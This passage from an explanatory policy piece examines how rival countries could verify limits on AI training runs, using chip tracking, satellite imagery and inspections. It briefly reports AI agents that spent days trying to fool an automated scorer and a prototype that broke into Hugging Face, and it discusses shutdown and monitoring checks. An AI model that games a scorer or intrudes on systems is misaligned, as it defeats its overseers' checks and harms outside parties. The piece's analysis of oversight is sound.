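If the two countries agreed to limit the size of training runs, each would want proof that the other was complying, which is much harder to check than an export licence. *Superintelligence Strategy* rejects a voluntary moratorium partly for this reason, arguing that each side would carry on for fear that the other was working in secret.

| | Export licence | Limit on training |
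|---|---|---|
| What officials check | One sale, its buyer and the intended use | Every large computing site and what it is doing |
| Who has the information | A seller who wants permission | A rival who may want to hide it |
| When they check | Mostly before shipment, and again if the use changes | For as long as the limit lasts |
| What happens if they miss something | A rival gains some computing power | A rival trains a model that the other side gave up |

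Inspectors would begin by finding the chips. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest using satellite images to detect undeclared data centres, and cameras to reveal tampering. A chip could also report its location to within tens or hundreds of kilometres by measuring how long signals take to reach it. That is accurate enough to show export officials that a chip has left the country, but not to identify the building it is in.

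Inspectors would then have to find out what the chips were doing. The same data centre can train a new model or run an old one for customers, and only the training would count towards the limit. Inspectors would also have to add up training done in different places and any later training of the same model. Hendrycks and colleagues propose chips that connect only to approved partners and cannot switch from running models to training them without permission.

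Hidden chips could exceed the limit quickly. Under the same assumptions as before, 10,000 chips would reach 10²⁶ operations in about nine and a half months, and 100,000 would take 29 days. An annual inspection would be too slow in either case.

Close inspection could also expose trade and military secrets. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that an AI system could examine a site's code and report only whether the site complied, though they call the idea speculative. Both countries would have to trust the system. The July agents spent days trying to fool an automated scorer, so an AI inspector would need testing against other AI systems that try to deceive it.

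Even a perfectly verified limit would not address some important risks. It would have to fall as training methods improved, and it would not cover the computing power that agents use after training. It also would not ensure that anyone supervises the models it allows. OpenAI's July prototype, for example, could have complied with such a limit and still broken into Hugging Face.

Governments worried mainly about loss of control could begin with checks that do not expose how models were made. An inspector could time how long a developer takes to shut down a group of test agents, or plant an unauthorised action to see whether the monitoring detects it. These checks would test the sites where most agents work, but they would not stop a government from running a secret project elsewhere.
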